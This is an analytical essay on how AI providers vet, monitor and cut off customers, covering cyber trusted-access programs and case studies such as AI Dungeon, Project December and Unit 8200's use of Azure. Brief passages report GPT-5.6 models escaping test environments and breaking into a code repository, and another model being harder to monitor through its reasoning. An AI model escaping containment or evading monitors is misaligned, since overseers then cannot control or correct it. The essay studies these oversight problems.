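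Microsoft monitors for abuse, and a customer can apply on a separate form to modify that monitoring. A hospital might apply to keep outsiders from reading patients' records. Microsoft considers only customers who have an account team or belong to an eligible program, and they must also meet other requirements. It may apply stricter criteria before turning off monitoring for some advanced models.

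Microsoft is right to treat requests to turn off guardrails separately from requests to turn off monitoring, because they carry different risks. If only the guardrails are off, Microsoft may still notice a customer who abuses the model. If only monitoring is off, it may miss attempted abuse, but the filter still stops much of it. If both are off, only the customer's own safeguards remain, and Microsoft would have little evidence of whether they work.

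Microsoft's eligibility rule, unlike Daybreak's, doesn't limit customers to internal work. A customer that turns the filter off may have end users, and must then replace the filter with its own safeguard.

### Blocked defenders and approved attackers

The case for trusted access begins with refusals, which hurt defenders more than attackers. Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. In February OpenAI cited the coming spread of such models as a reason to equip defenders first.

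Approved users and OpenAI itself have used the less restricted models to find real software flaws. In a testimonial in OpenAI's own announcement, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that his team had worked on and off for weeks to solve with earlier models. Better evidence comes from software makers who had to act on the results. Google fixed a serious flaw that OpenAI's researchers had found in Chrome with the model's help, and Mozilla began issuing fixes for 81 high-severity flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to find in its Firefox browser. These results show more about what the models can do for careful researchers at OpenAI than about what happens when thousands of outside customers have them.

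Some arithmetic helps to weigh the two sides. Suppose that 10,000 people want help with an advanced security task and that 100 of them are attackers. Vetting approves 90 percent of the defenders and 20 percent of the attackers, which are invented rates. Approved customers get an answer 95 percent of the time and everybody else 1.5 percent of the time, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6. If each person asks once, the results are:

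| | Answers to defenders | Answers to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted access | about 149 | 1.5 |
| Trusted access | about 8,479 | about 20 |

Vetting has turned away four attackers in five, but attackers still get about 13 times as many answers as before. Defenders gain about 445 answers for each extra one that reaches an attacker, so the program is worth running if an answer does less than 445 times as much harm in an attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's. That seems likely for an explanation of how a malicious program works. It is much less certain for a working attack on software that runs power stations, because a single use could do enormous damage.

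The ratio of approved defenders to approved attackers depends only on the vetting. Halving the share of attackers who pass would double the ratio, but the gain would disappear if the share of defenders who pass also halved. A stricter check therefore helps only if attackers find the new requirement harder to meet than defenders do. An identity check does little to raise the ratio, because many attackers can pass it too. Questions about a security team's past work should separate the two groups better, although they also exclude more beginners.

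Approving an attacker adds little harm if they can already get the same answer from an open-weight model. This argument weakens as restricted models improve. If GPT-6 Cyber really outperforms every other model on most cyber tasks, an attacker who gets into a Red account gains capabilities that open-weight models don't offer.

### Small teams

According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models. OpenAI's test supports their complaint for advanced work, where Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent. Whether the applicant is an individual or an organization matters most here, because a freelance penetration tester with 20 years of experience can't apply for Red, while a large firm can apply and then let a new employee use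 it.

Most of the first members OpenAI named were large organizations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, of which eight are banks or other financial companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI also gave grants to smaller security firms, such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep. It has since offered $1 billion in Daybreak credits, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, critical infrastructure organizations and maintainers of open-source software.

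Credits address price, which is a serious barrier. OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux cost $1.2 million. But applying for credits doesn't guarantee access to the models, and money doesn't make a one-person business eligible for Red. OpenAI could let an established organization, such as a professional body or software foundation, vouch for individual researchers and take some responsibility for them.

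### Stolen accounts and missed warnings

Less restricted accounts are worth more to a thief. Hardware keys greatly reduce the danger from phishing, because the user has no password to give away, but they don't help once malware controls a computer where an employee has already signed in. API keys are text and can leak in a file. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed, so a thief with a leaked key would also have to get into the customer's network.

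Monitoring becomes harder as the model becomes more permissive, even if OpenAI records everything. Suppose an alarm flags accounts that ask for help attacking a live system, and that 1 account in 1,000 is controlled by a malicious user. The alarm flags 90 percent of those accounts. Among ordinary customers, it also flags 1 percent of honest accounts, so about 1 flagged account in 12 is malicious. Among penetration testers, who attack live systems for a living, it might flag 60 percent of honest accounts, so only about 1 flagged account in 670 is malicious. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, because honest members of a cyber program do things that would look suspicious elsewhere.

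If customers registered the systems they may test, OpenAI could detect misuse better by looking for requests aimed at anything else. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". This training guards against the model attacking systems outside that scope, but not against a thief, who can set the scope himself. OpenAI has also added monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber, with more frequent check-ins between the model and the company when a request involves high-risk behavior.

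Vetting customers also doesn't address what a model may do without being asked. In summer 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a large online repository of AI code. The user was OpenAI itself, which would pass any identity check. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means behavior the developer didn't intend.

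OpenAI's main defenses against this depend partly on the customer. It strongly encourages Codex users in Daybreak to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen. It also advises them to run the models in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test the isolation regularly. These are again downstream mitigations, and most of them are advice, so approval doesn't show that a customer follows them.

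The evidence on how well a provider can monitor Astra is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The lower number of flags could partly reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed.

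### Members and known misuse

OpenAI has published only rough membership figures. In April it was expanding membership to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and in November it still put the number of security professionals in Daybreak at "thousands". A breakdown by tier would be more useful, because a thousand people with Red access pose a very different risk from a thousand with Blue access.

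In November OpenAI also reported a rise in attempts to misuse AI by malicious hackers and by groups trying to copy its models. OpenAI was describing misuse in general, so the report doesn't show how much came from vetted customers or from people who had taken over their accounts. To judge the vetting, an outsider would need to know how many approved accounts OpenAI had closed for abuse and roughly how many abusive ones it had missed.

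OpenAI has disclosed one failure of the vetting itself, the verification error that made some individual Blue customers reapply. The error suggests OpenAI had been refusing fewer requests from some people it had not properly checked. Its notice doesn't state how many accounts were affected or how long they had access.

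## Finding and stopping breaches after approval

After approving a customer, a provider still has to learn when a safeguard fails. In most of five well-documented cases from 2020 to 2025, someone other than the provider noticed the failure first.

### A Reddit bot that ran on Philosopher AI

In autumn 2020 an account called thegentlemetre was posting about once a minute on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the pace made the writer Philip Winston suspicious, and the posts reminded him of GPT-3. He shared his theory on a forum for GPT-3 users, who suspected the posts came from Philosopher AI, a public app that answered questions at length. One clue, Gizmodo reported, was that the posts tended to be six paragraphs long, the most the app would write.

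Murat Ayfer, the app's developer, confirmed that the posts came from it. He wrote that his bot detection seemed to be broken and that he was fixing it, and the posts stopped. The bot had been running for just over a week. It mixed harmless stories with conspiracy theories and comments on sensitive subjects, according to AI Incident Database's *Murat Ayfer*. The same source also lists complaints from September 2020 about the app's offensive answers on feminism and Ethiopia.

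It is unclear whether OpenAI had formally approved Philosopher AI, since the company began requiring reviews at about that time. A review might not have helped, because the safeguard Ayfer had built later stopped working.

OpenAI would have struggled to spot the bot in its own traffic. The bot sent its questions through Ayfer's app, which passed them to OpenAI along with everyone else's. Suppose that 2,000 people each asked the app 20 questions a day, or 40,000 in total. A bot asking one question a minute would add 1,440, less than 4 percent. But if the app passed along an identifier for each end user, the bot would stand out as a single user asking 72 times the usual number of questions. The identifier need not reveal the user's name.

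### AI Dungeon's missing filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type what their character does and a model writes what happens next. Latitude, the startup that makes it, moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020 with early access from OpenAI, which used the game in its marketing. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

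In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI found that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. The game had been running on GPT-3 for nine months, and players had posted publicly since its early months that it sometimes wrote such scenes. All of the players' words and the model's answers had passed through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could have found the problem earlier if it had been looking.

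Latitude, by contrast, says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed such material in early 2021 among stories that players had published, and that it raised the matter with OpenAI. Both accounts may be partly right, because Latitude could easily see published stories, while OpenAI's system also covered private ones.

OpenAI told Latitude to write its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's. Latitude thought OpenAI's filter was too strict for an adventure game because it blocked sex and fantasy violence in general. It also believed that OpenAI might shut the game down. It started testing a filter on 26 April without telling players and explained it a day later, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

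The filter worked poorly. It flagged "8-year-old laptop", and Latitude's software banned some players by mistake. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude also had its staff read players' stories, which players saw as an invasion of privacy. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Thousands of people joined the online community of NovelAI, a rival built on an open-source model that OpenAI did not oversee.

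Latitude later learned that many of the players hadn't been at fault. Members of its community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game, and Latitude says OpenAI's base model contained some too. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene unprompted, and Latitude had banned some players for text they didn't write. This mistake is easy to make in a story game because each request usually contains the story so far, including the model's own sentences. A filter that scans requests has to separate the player's words from the model's before anyone blames the player.

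After the discovery, OpenAI required Latitude to use OpenAI's filter. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a compromise the companies reached in August 2021. When a request triggered the filter, one of Latitude's own models would answer it under Latitude's content policy. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories that month. The compromise spared honest players many false alarms, but the filter now determined only which company's model wrote the text, so OpenAI's traffic would look cleaner regardless of what players were reading.

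### Project December and the monitoring tool

Jason Rohrer, a video game designer, launched the chatbot service Project December in 2020 using a borrowed test credential, so OpenAI had not approved it. Users could create a character by writing a short description and one sample line of speech. One user, Joshua Barbeau, made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. The story reached the press in July 2021, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Mimics Deceased Fiancée, Raising Ethical and Misinformation Concerns* (2021).

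Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article, OpenAI told him it was worried that people would make racist or overtly sexual chatbots, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer told CodeNewbie that he had kept his service running for about a year only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

OpenAI offered to let the service continue if Rohrer limited it and added automated monitoring that would record conversations and flag some of them. He refused because he considered the monitoring a gross violation of his users' privacy. On 1 September 2021 he posted that OpenAI had emailed him to end his access. The service ran for a time on weaker models before he closed it.

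Rohrer argued that adults can choose to talk to a machine and that no conversation is more private than one with a machine. Users might well agree, and might tell a chatbot things they wouldn't say if they knew a stranger could read them. But OpenAI feared that a chatbot's answer might encourage a depressed user to kill himself. Without monitoring, the developer would probably learn of such an answer only if somebody complained, and the user might be unable to complain.

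Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that Rohrer also claimed OpenAI was searching every customer's prompts for "Samantha", the name of his best-known chatbot, and closing the accounts where it appeared. If so, this was a crude way to enforce a ban, because it would catch a novelist with a character called Samantha and miss the same chatbot under another name.

### Uber's face checks

The next possible breach involved something that never passes through an API. Uber Eats checked its British couriers with software based on Microsoft's face recognition, and couriers had to pass a selfie check before they could work. Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, had worked for Uber Eats since November 2019. In 2021 the company removed his account because of "continued mismatches", according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

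Manjang brought a discrimination claim against Uber, and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), helped fund it. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* announced a financial settlement in March 2024. A judge had refused to strike out the claim, but the parties settled before the full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the checks were discriminatory. Some coverage wrongly reported that a tribunal had ruled that they were.

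Uber said its process included "robust human review" so that software alone would not decide a person's livelihood, but Manjang claimed that no person had reviewed his checks. He amended his claim three times as Uber disclosed more about how it verified couriers, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*. The case revealed details that Microsoft could not have found in its traffic.

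Microsoft had not yet put face recognition under its Limited Access policy when Manjang lost his account, so his case is not evidence that approval failed. It does show that testing a promise of human oversight can take years. Manjang got his account back, but the settlement came about three years after he lost it. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* notes that Microsoft had already accepted that its software was less accurate for some groups. Microsoft therefore had reason to ask customers for evidence of human review before any courier complained.

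### An Israeli military unit's use of Azure

Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The newspaper's investigation with two Israeli publications found that the unit had stored millions of calls since 2022, according to Arab News' *Microsoft terminates Israel's access to technology it used for mass surveillance*.

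Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that reviews of the Israeli defense ministry's use of its technology had found no evidence that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza. It said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But The Guardian's sources said the recordings were stored in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, where the main obstacle to finding them was Microsoft's promise not to read customers' content.

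Microsoft kept that promise during the second review, which an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, conducted. The lawyers worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and emails, and found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Its president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and wrote that the newspaper's sources had "information we could not access".

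The unit seems to have moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* collects reporting that the unit moved them within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared, which is quick for a legal review but slow if the aim was to interrupt the storage. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

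Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report of June 2026, mentions one set of requests from the Israeli government that the company reviewed individually. These were for emergency help rescuing hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023, and Microsoft granted some and refused others. The disabled subscriptions, however, belonged to a "standard commercial relationship", and the use that led to the cutoff was cloud storage, an ordinary product that needs no special approval.

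Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft's final report doesn't mention his departure, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). If his office wasn't open with headquarters, that is a warning for Limited Access, which admits only customers with an account team. An account team knows the customer well but also has an interest in protecting sales.

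In a shareholder proposal, the advocacy group IPJC (2026) argues that the case shows that Microsoft's checks are ineffective and that the company may be missing other abuses. The proposal goes too far in claiming that Microsoft confirmed the storage of mass surveillance data, since nobody at Microsoft looked at the contents. Its main point, about other abuses, is harder to answer. It cites reports that US immigration authorities use Microsoft's cloud in their crackdown. Microsoft has said that it does "not believe" they use it for mass surveillance, but some of its employees have filed internal ethics reports about this. Microsoft can hardly be sure unless it examines how these customers use its cloud.

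### Who noticed

| Case | Had the provider approved the use? | Safeguard that failed or was missing | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit bot on Philosopher AI | Unclear | Bot detection | Reddit users | Just over a week |
| AI Dungeon | Yes, with an exemption from OpenAI's filter | Filter for sexual content involving minors | OpenAI's monitoring, or Latitude by its own account; players had complained earlier | About nine months on GPT-3 |
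| Project December | No | Monitoring of conversations | The press, then OpenAI | About a year |
| Uber Eats | Not under Limited Access at the time | Human review, though Uber disputes this | The courier | About three years from removal to settlement |
| Unit 8200 on Azure | No, only a standard contract | A ban on mass surveillance, which relied on the customer's promise | The press | About three years |

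At most one of these breaches was discovered by the provider's own monitoring. That count probably understates how many breaches monitoring catches, because breaches that a provider catches early and handles quietly seldom make the news, while those that journalists find do. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, which suggests that many breaches never became public.

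How a provider can find a breach depends on the kind of breach. OpenAI could find forbidden text in AI Dungeon because the text itself was the breach. In the Uber case, the breach, if there was one, was in what Uber's staff did, and Microsoft could have learned of it only from Uber or a courier. In the Unit 8200 case, the relevant data was on Microsoft's own computers, and only the company's privacy promise kept it from looking.

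### The tools a provider has left

Monitoring doesn't always require reading content. Covington's lawyers found useful evidence in records of what the ministry had bought and used. A provider could routinely compare such records with the approved use, rather than wait for a newspaper to report a problem. If a customer registers to transcribe its own support calls and then stores far more audio than its support line could produce, the provider should ask why. The comparison can't establish what the recordings are, but it lets the provider question the customer without breaking any promise about privacy.

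End-user identifiers help the provider act against one person instead of a whole product. If OpenAI could have told Latitude which few accounts were causing most of the trouble, Latitude might have been able to use a narrower filter. But the deployer assigns the identifiers, so a careless deployer may give every request the same code, and a dishonest one can invent new codes. A person who opens ten accounts with the deployer also appears to the provider as ten people.

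Abuse reports can reveal breaches that API traffic doesn't show, provided they reach the provider. Manjang's dispute was with Uber, which had little reason to pass his complaint to Microsoft. A provider could require deployers to display a reporting address that the provider itself monitors. Microsoft has opened an anonymous channel where its own employees can report suspected misuse of its technology. An employee on a project may well know what a customer is storing, so this could be more useful than another contractual ban, but only if employees trust that they will be protected.

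Re-verification means checking an approved customer again, either on a schedule or after some event. It would have caught Rohrer's borrowed credential, since the account wasn't in his name. It would not have helped with AI Dungeon if the provider had only asked Latitude to confirm its address. To catch a missing filter, a provider would have to ask for recent evidence, such as last month's test results.

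The events that trigger a check matter as much as the schedule. In its 2026 report, Microsoft committed to reviewing its policies and how it applies them when the scope of a customer's work changes or new events occur. It also promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, but only a later review could have caught a use that developed after the contract began.

A warning works best when it names the problem and leaves time to fix it. OpenAI told Latitude what the problem was but gave it too little time, which made the filter worse. Daily Dot describes a vaguer warning to a man named Blumenthal, who built a custom version of ChatGPT to answer questions about court documents on Jeffrey Epstein. Blumenthal was not an API customer, but API customers also fear this kind of warning. OpenAI told him that its systems had flagged requests associated with his account and that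 it might end his access. His tool had gone viral, so he may not have known which users had made those requests.

Suspension can cover one feature, one subscription or the whole account. Microsoft disabled particular services but kept protecting Israel's networks against attack. A narrow suspension also spares end users who did nothing wrong. If Microsoft had cut off Uber's face checks entirely because Uber couldn't prove that people reviewed rejections, couriers, including those the human review was meant to protect, might have been unable to log in for work until Uber had a replacement.

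### Why a cutoff frightens large customers less

Suppose a deployer cares only about money. Let *d* again be the chance that the provider notices a breach within a year, *a* the chance that it then ends the deployer's access, and *L* what the deployer would lose. The deployer has a financial reason to keep the safeguard if it costs less per year than

*d* × *a* × *L*.

In an invented example, a startup earns $1 million a year, all from a product built on one model. If *d* is 0.2, *a* is 0.9 and losing access would cost the whole $1 million, the threat justifies spending up to $180,000 on the safeguard, or 18 percent of revenue. A second company has $1 billion in revenue, of which 5 percent depends on the provider. It could keep nine-tenths of that by moving to a rival, so it would lose $5 million. The provider is reluctant to lose a large contract, so *a* is only 0.3. With the same *d*, the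 threat justifies spending up to $300,000, or 0.03 percent of revenue. Even if the provider were certain to notice a breach, the figure would rise only to 0.15 percent. Moderate changes to these numbers wouldn't close the gap between the two companies.

The Israeli ministry had such alternatives. By May 2026 Israel had already moved some of its military cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry was still expected to renew important contracts with Microsoft, probably on a smaller scale, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. A complete break would have cost Microsoft a good deal too, since its contract with the ministry was worth $133 million, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says There's No Evidence Its Azure and AI Models Have Harmed*.

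A 2026 case shows the same limits from OpenAI's side. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers AI models from several companies, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because it believed that Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It didn't base the decision on any breach by Cursor. SpaceX's AI business also competes with OpenAI, so commercial rivalry may have played a part.

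OpenAI treated SpaceXAI's acquisition of Cursor as a reason to reconsider Cursor's access, whereas Conversion.ai seems to have bought the writing tool Shortly and kept its approval. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice that its contract allowed and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. A GPT-3 developer who launched without approval, by contrast, could lose access with no notice. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded to the planned shutoff by saying that OpenAI served only 5 percent of the tool's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

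Large customers also attract more attention, which can partly make up for a weak threat of being cut off. Journalists investigate armies and large companies more often than homework apps, and Microsoft's employees and shareholders kept pressing it about Israel. Microsoft eventually cut off a very large customer, and the decision made news around the world. Small deployers face a strong threat of being cut off but are less likely to attract journalists.

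Threatening to cut off access doesn't always produce a safeguard, even with small deployers. Rohrer gave up GPT-3 instead of installing the monitoring tool. Latitude complied because it had no other supplier at the time, but it has since changed its main provider and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depends on any one company. OpenAI's threat gave Latitude a reason to reduce its dependence, which would make a similar threat less effective in the future.

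A provider has more power over a large customer as long as its next model is better than anything rivals offer. OpenAI told Cursor it would withhold future models while the old ones kept running. Withholding a new model disrupts end users less than switching off one they already rely on, so the threat is more credible.

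## Narrowing, ending or bringing back a review

OpenAI ended its review of GPT-3 applications in stages between late 2021 and late 2022, reasoning that monitoring could replace it. Most of the steps appear in the changelog of its usage policies. Four years later, according to the same changelog, OpenAI added new approval requirements for customers whose conduct is hard to monitor.

### How OpenAI's review ended

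Until November 2021, developers needed OpenAI's approval even to experiment with GPT-3. On 18 November OpenAI removed the waitlist, so anyone in a supported country could sign up. Developers still needed approval for "production-scale applications", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for products and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had found was "really, really low", but he gave no figure. He also saw value in building up safety tools and staff while the stakes were low.

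OpenAI made one rule stricter that week, banning adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. A flat ban is easier to automate than case-by-case judgment, but it also blocks acceptable uses.

In January 2022 OpenAI simplified its guidelines on copywriting and articles. In March it reorganized its rules as "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. On 25 October it announced that developers no longer had to wait for its answer and that it had moved to an "outcomes-based approach", which presumably means judging what an application does instead of prescribing how to build it.

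| Period | What a developer had to do before launch | What OpenAI learned before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Until 18 November 2021 | Get off the waitlist, then pass the review | Who the developer was, the product and the planned safeguards |
| 18 November 2021 to 25 October 2022 | Pass the review | The product and the planned safeguards |
| 25 October to 9 November 2022 | Submit a short form and confirm compliance | A brief description, a video and any safeguards the developer chose to mention |
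| From 9 November 2022 | Follow the policies | Only what the test traffic showed |

The October form asked for about two sentences of description and a screen recording of less than two minutes. The older form required the video to include an irrelevant or inappropriate input and asked developers to list their safeguards. The new one invited them to point out "any safety features or processes", so a developer without any could say nothing. But OpenAI also let developers launch only if they sent an identifier for each end user, which was a good condition because OpenAI could check for the identifiers in its own traffic.

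Developers on OpenAI's forum had mixed feelings about the new system. One participant in *New Open AI App Review Process* called it "a sort of self-assessment" and was glad of the speed. Another worried about spending months on an app and then discovering that he had misunderstood the rules. A third wanted OpenAI to offer approval in principle before launch. The old review had helped such developers, since a refusal does less harm before launch than after it.

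Self-assessment lasted 15 days, which was hardly enough time for OpenAI to learn whether developers were assessing themselves honestly. On 9 November it stopped requiring registration and announced that it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. In February 2023 it merged its policies and added more specific guidance on what it disallowed in high-risk industries. Developers needed clearer guidance because OpenAI was not checking before launch whether they had understood the rules.

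OpenAI explained the decision on 1 March 2023 in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. It listed the end of the review, "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring", among the changes it had made after six months of customer feedback. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported the removal as a coming change, although the requirement had been gone for almost four months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest priorities was becoming "super friendly to developers".

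The same list of changes included a default 30-day limit on keeping API customers' data, with stricter options for some. This protects customers' privacy but also restricts monitoring. If a complaint in June concerns answers a product gave in April, the ordinary records may already have been deleted.

One of the first customers for the new model was Snap, which offered subscribers a "friendly, customizable chatbot" called My AI. OpenAI had rarely approved social chatbots under its 2021 guidelines. It may well have examined My AI closely because it was promoting the product, but other developers no longer had to submit similar chatbots for review.

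### What a high approval rate can mean

OpenAI also defended the change by saying that it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" it vetted, Engadget reported. A high approval rate can have several causes, and they support different decisions about the review. The rate alone makes it seem that the review delays thousands of honest developers for very little benefit.

Suppose that 1,000 developers apply and OpenAI approves 950. Perhaps only 50 of the proposals were bad, and the reviewers refused exactly those. Or the published rules may have kept another 200 bad proposals from ever reaching the reviewers. Or the review may have been lenient, with 250 bad proposals among the 1,000, of which the reviewers caught 50. With these invented figures, and if everyone launches once the review ends, the results are:

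| | Few bad proposals | Rules deter bad proposals | Lenient review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bad apps among live ones, with the review | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Bad apps among live ones, after the review ends | 5% | 21% | 25% |

Ending the review was reasonable if bad proposals were simply rare and monitoring could deal with the few that followed. Welinder's remark supports the view that they were rare, and so does OpenAI's 2022 report that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, a small number compared with tens of thousands of developers. But both reflect only the misuse that OpenAI noticed.

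There is better evidence that the rules deterred people. The health startup on the forum had given up most of its planned uses after reading the guidelines, and other developers were afraid to ask for more than 40 or 50 tokens. OpenAI's rules stayed in force after the review ended, so some of the deterrence probably survived. But under the review, OpenAI was almost certain to refuse a forbidden product if the developer described it honestly. Afterwards there was only some chance that OpenAI would notice the product, and a developer who thought it wouldn't might go ahead.

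The review may also have been lenient, since reviewers relied mainly on the developer's own answers and a short video. If so, ending it removed little protection, but the leniency would also have been a reason to consider a better review, which OpenAI's argument from the approval rate leaves out.

The approval rate doesn't show how often the review improved a product, since developers could change a refused product and apply again. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applications pass as submitted, 250 pass after the developer adds a filter or narrows the topic, and 50 never pass. The approval rate is still 95 percent, but the review has improved a quarter of the applications.

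OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations with data that it was well placed to collect:

- Reasons for refusal would show whether reviewers were catching things that monitoring could also catch. Forbidden text shows up in API traffic, but a missing employee who was supposed to check every answer does not.
- A comparison of first and final applications would show how many products the review had changed, and whether the changes concerned safeguards or only paperwork.
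- Breach rates before and after the change would show whether the review had been holding anything back. A low rate throughout would mean that bad proposals were rare, a jump would point to deterrence, and a high rate throughout would point to leniency.

Comparing breach rates from before and after OpenAI changed its review can be misleading, because the company changed its monitoring at about the same time. If a monitor that used to catch 20 percent of breaches now catches 60 percent, the number of recorded breaches triples even if customers behave the same way. A fair comparison would have required OpenAI to run the same monitor on traffic from both periods before it deleted the older records.

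OpenAI published none of these data with its announcement, and it gave no figure for the "overwhelming majority". It had counted more than 300 live applications in March 2021, but an approval rate can't be calculated without the number of applicants. It also gave no detection rate to support its claim that monitoring had "significantly improved". Based on the forum posts, deterrence is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the high approval rate. It is also one of the explanations under which ending a review does the most damage.

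In OpenAI's favor, monitoring can continue every day, while a review happens once, so monitoring was always better suited to products that went wrong later. But it didn't replace the plan for preventing misuse that the review had required each developer to write. After November 2022, OpenAI no longer asked most developers for one.

### From registered uses to designated models at Microsoft

After OpenAI dropped its review, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, still required much more of its customers than OpenAI did. Under an early version of Microsoft's rules, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only approved enterprise customers and partners could use the models. Each had to attest to every planned use, chosen from a list that varied by model, and submit another form to add a use later. Microsoft limited customers to the uses they had attested to and could ask them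 to verify those uses again. A company that Microsoft turned away could use closely related models through OpenAI without registering anything.

By September 2025 Microsoft required registration for particular models. *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (Brady, 2025) listed four GPT-5 models, and only gpt-5 itself needed registration. Customers who already had access to o3, an earlier reasoning model, didn't have to apply again. Microsoft also required registration for the newest version of its model router, which chooses a model for each request. Otherwise an unregistered customer could have reached gpt-5 through the router.

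gpt-5-chat needed no registration and was the model most suited to talking with the public. A company could therefore put a chatbot in front of thousands of strangers without telling Microsoft its purpose, but had to register before its own engineers could use gpt-5. That makes sense if Microsoft was worried about what a skilled person could do with the strongest model, but it does not check a deployer's safeguards. Likewise, carrying over approval from o3 makes sense if the approval concerned the customer, but an approval that concerned the use would need a new review of what the stronger model made possible.

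Under Microsoft's current rules, any Azure customer may use models not designated as Limited Access for whatever the terms and the code of conduct allow. Customers need approval only to turn off these models' guardrails or change abuse monitoring. Face recognition and synthetic voices still have their own rules.

This arrangement puts Microsoft's effort where an approval adds the most risk, and it spares small businesses a form that nobody may have read carefully. But Microsoft no longer has a record of what most customers intended to do. Suppose a law firm signs up to summarize contracts, and its account then starts sending thousands of short conversations late at night. Microsoft can't compare this traffic with a registration form and ask about the mismatch, as it could have under the old rule. The old form didn't help, though, if a customer had ticked every plausible use to avoid filling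 out a second one.

### Where approval came back

OpenAI brought back a review in December 2025 for apps that other companies offer inside ChatGPT. Developers submit testing guidelines, the countries where the app should be available and details of how ChatGPT connects to their service, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. They can then publish apps that meet OpenAI's quality and safety standards. OpenAI has reason to review these apps first, because users find them inside ChatGPT and may blame OpenAI for what the apps do.

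The new review has been slow for some developers. A participant in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* was holding back small improvements for mobile users because approval might take another 90 days. In *Faster Apps review for already approved Apps*, a developer found a bug after approval, decided not to publish until it was fixed, and expected to wait another three months. The old GPT-3 review typically took two business days. A few complaints don't establish the usual wait, but they show that reviewing every change can delay improvements and fixes. A developer who finds a hole in a safety filter may put off repairing it for the same reason.

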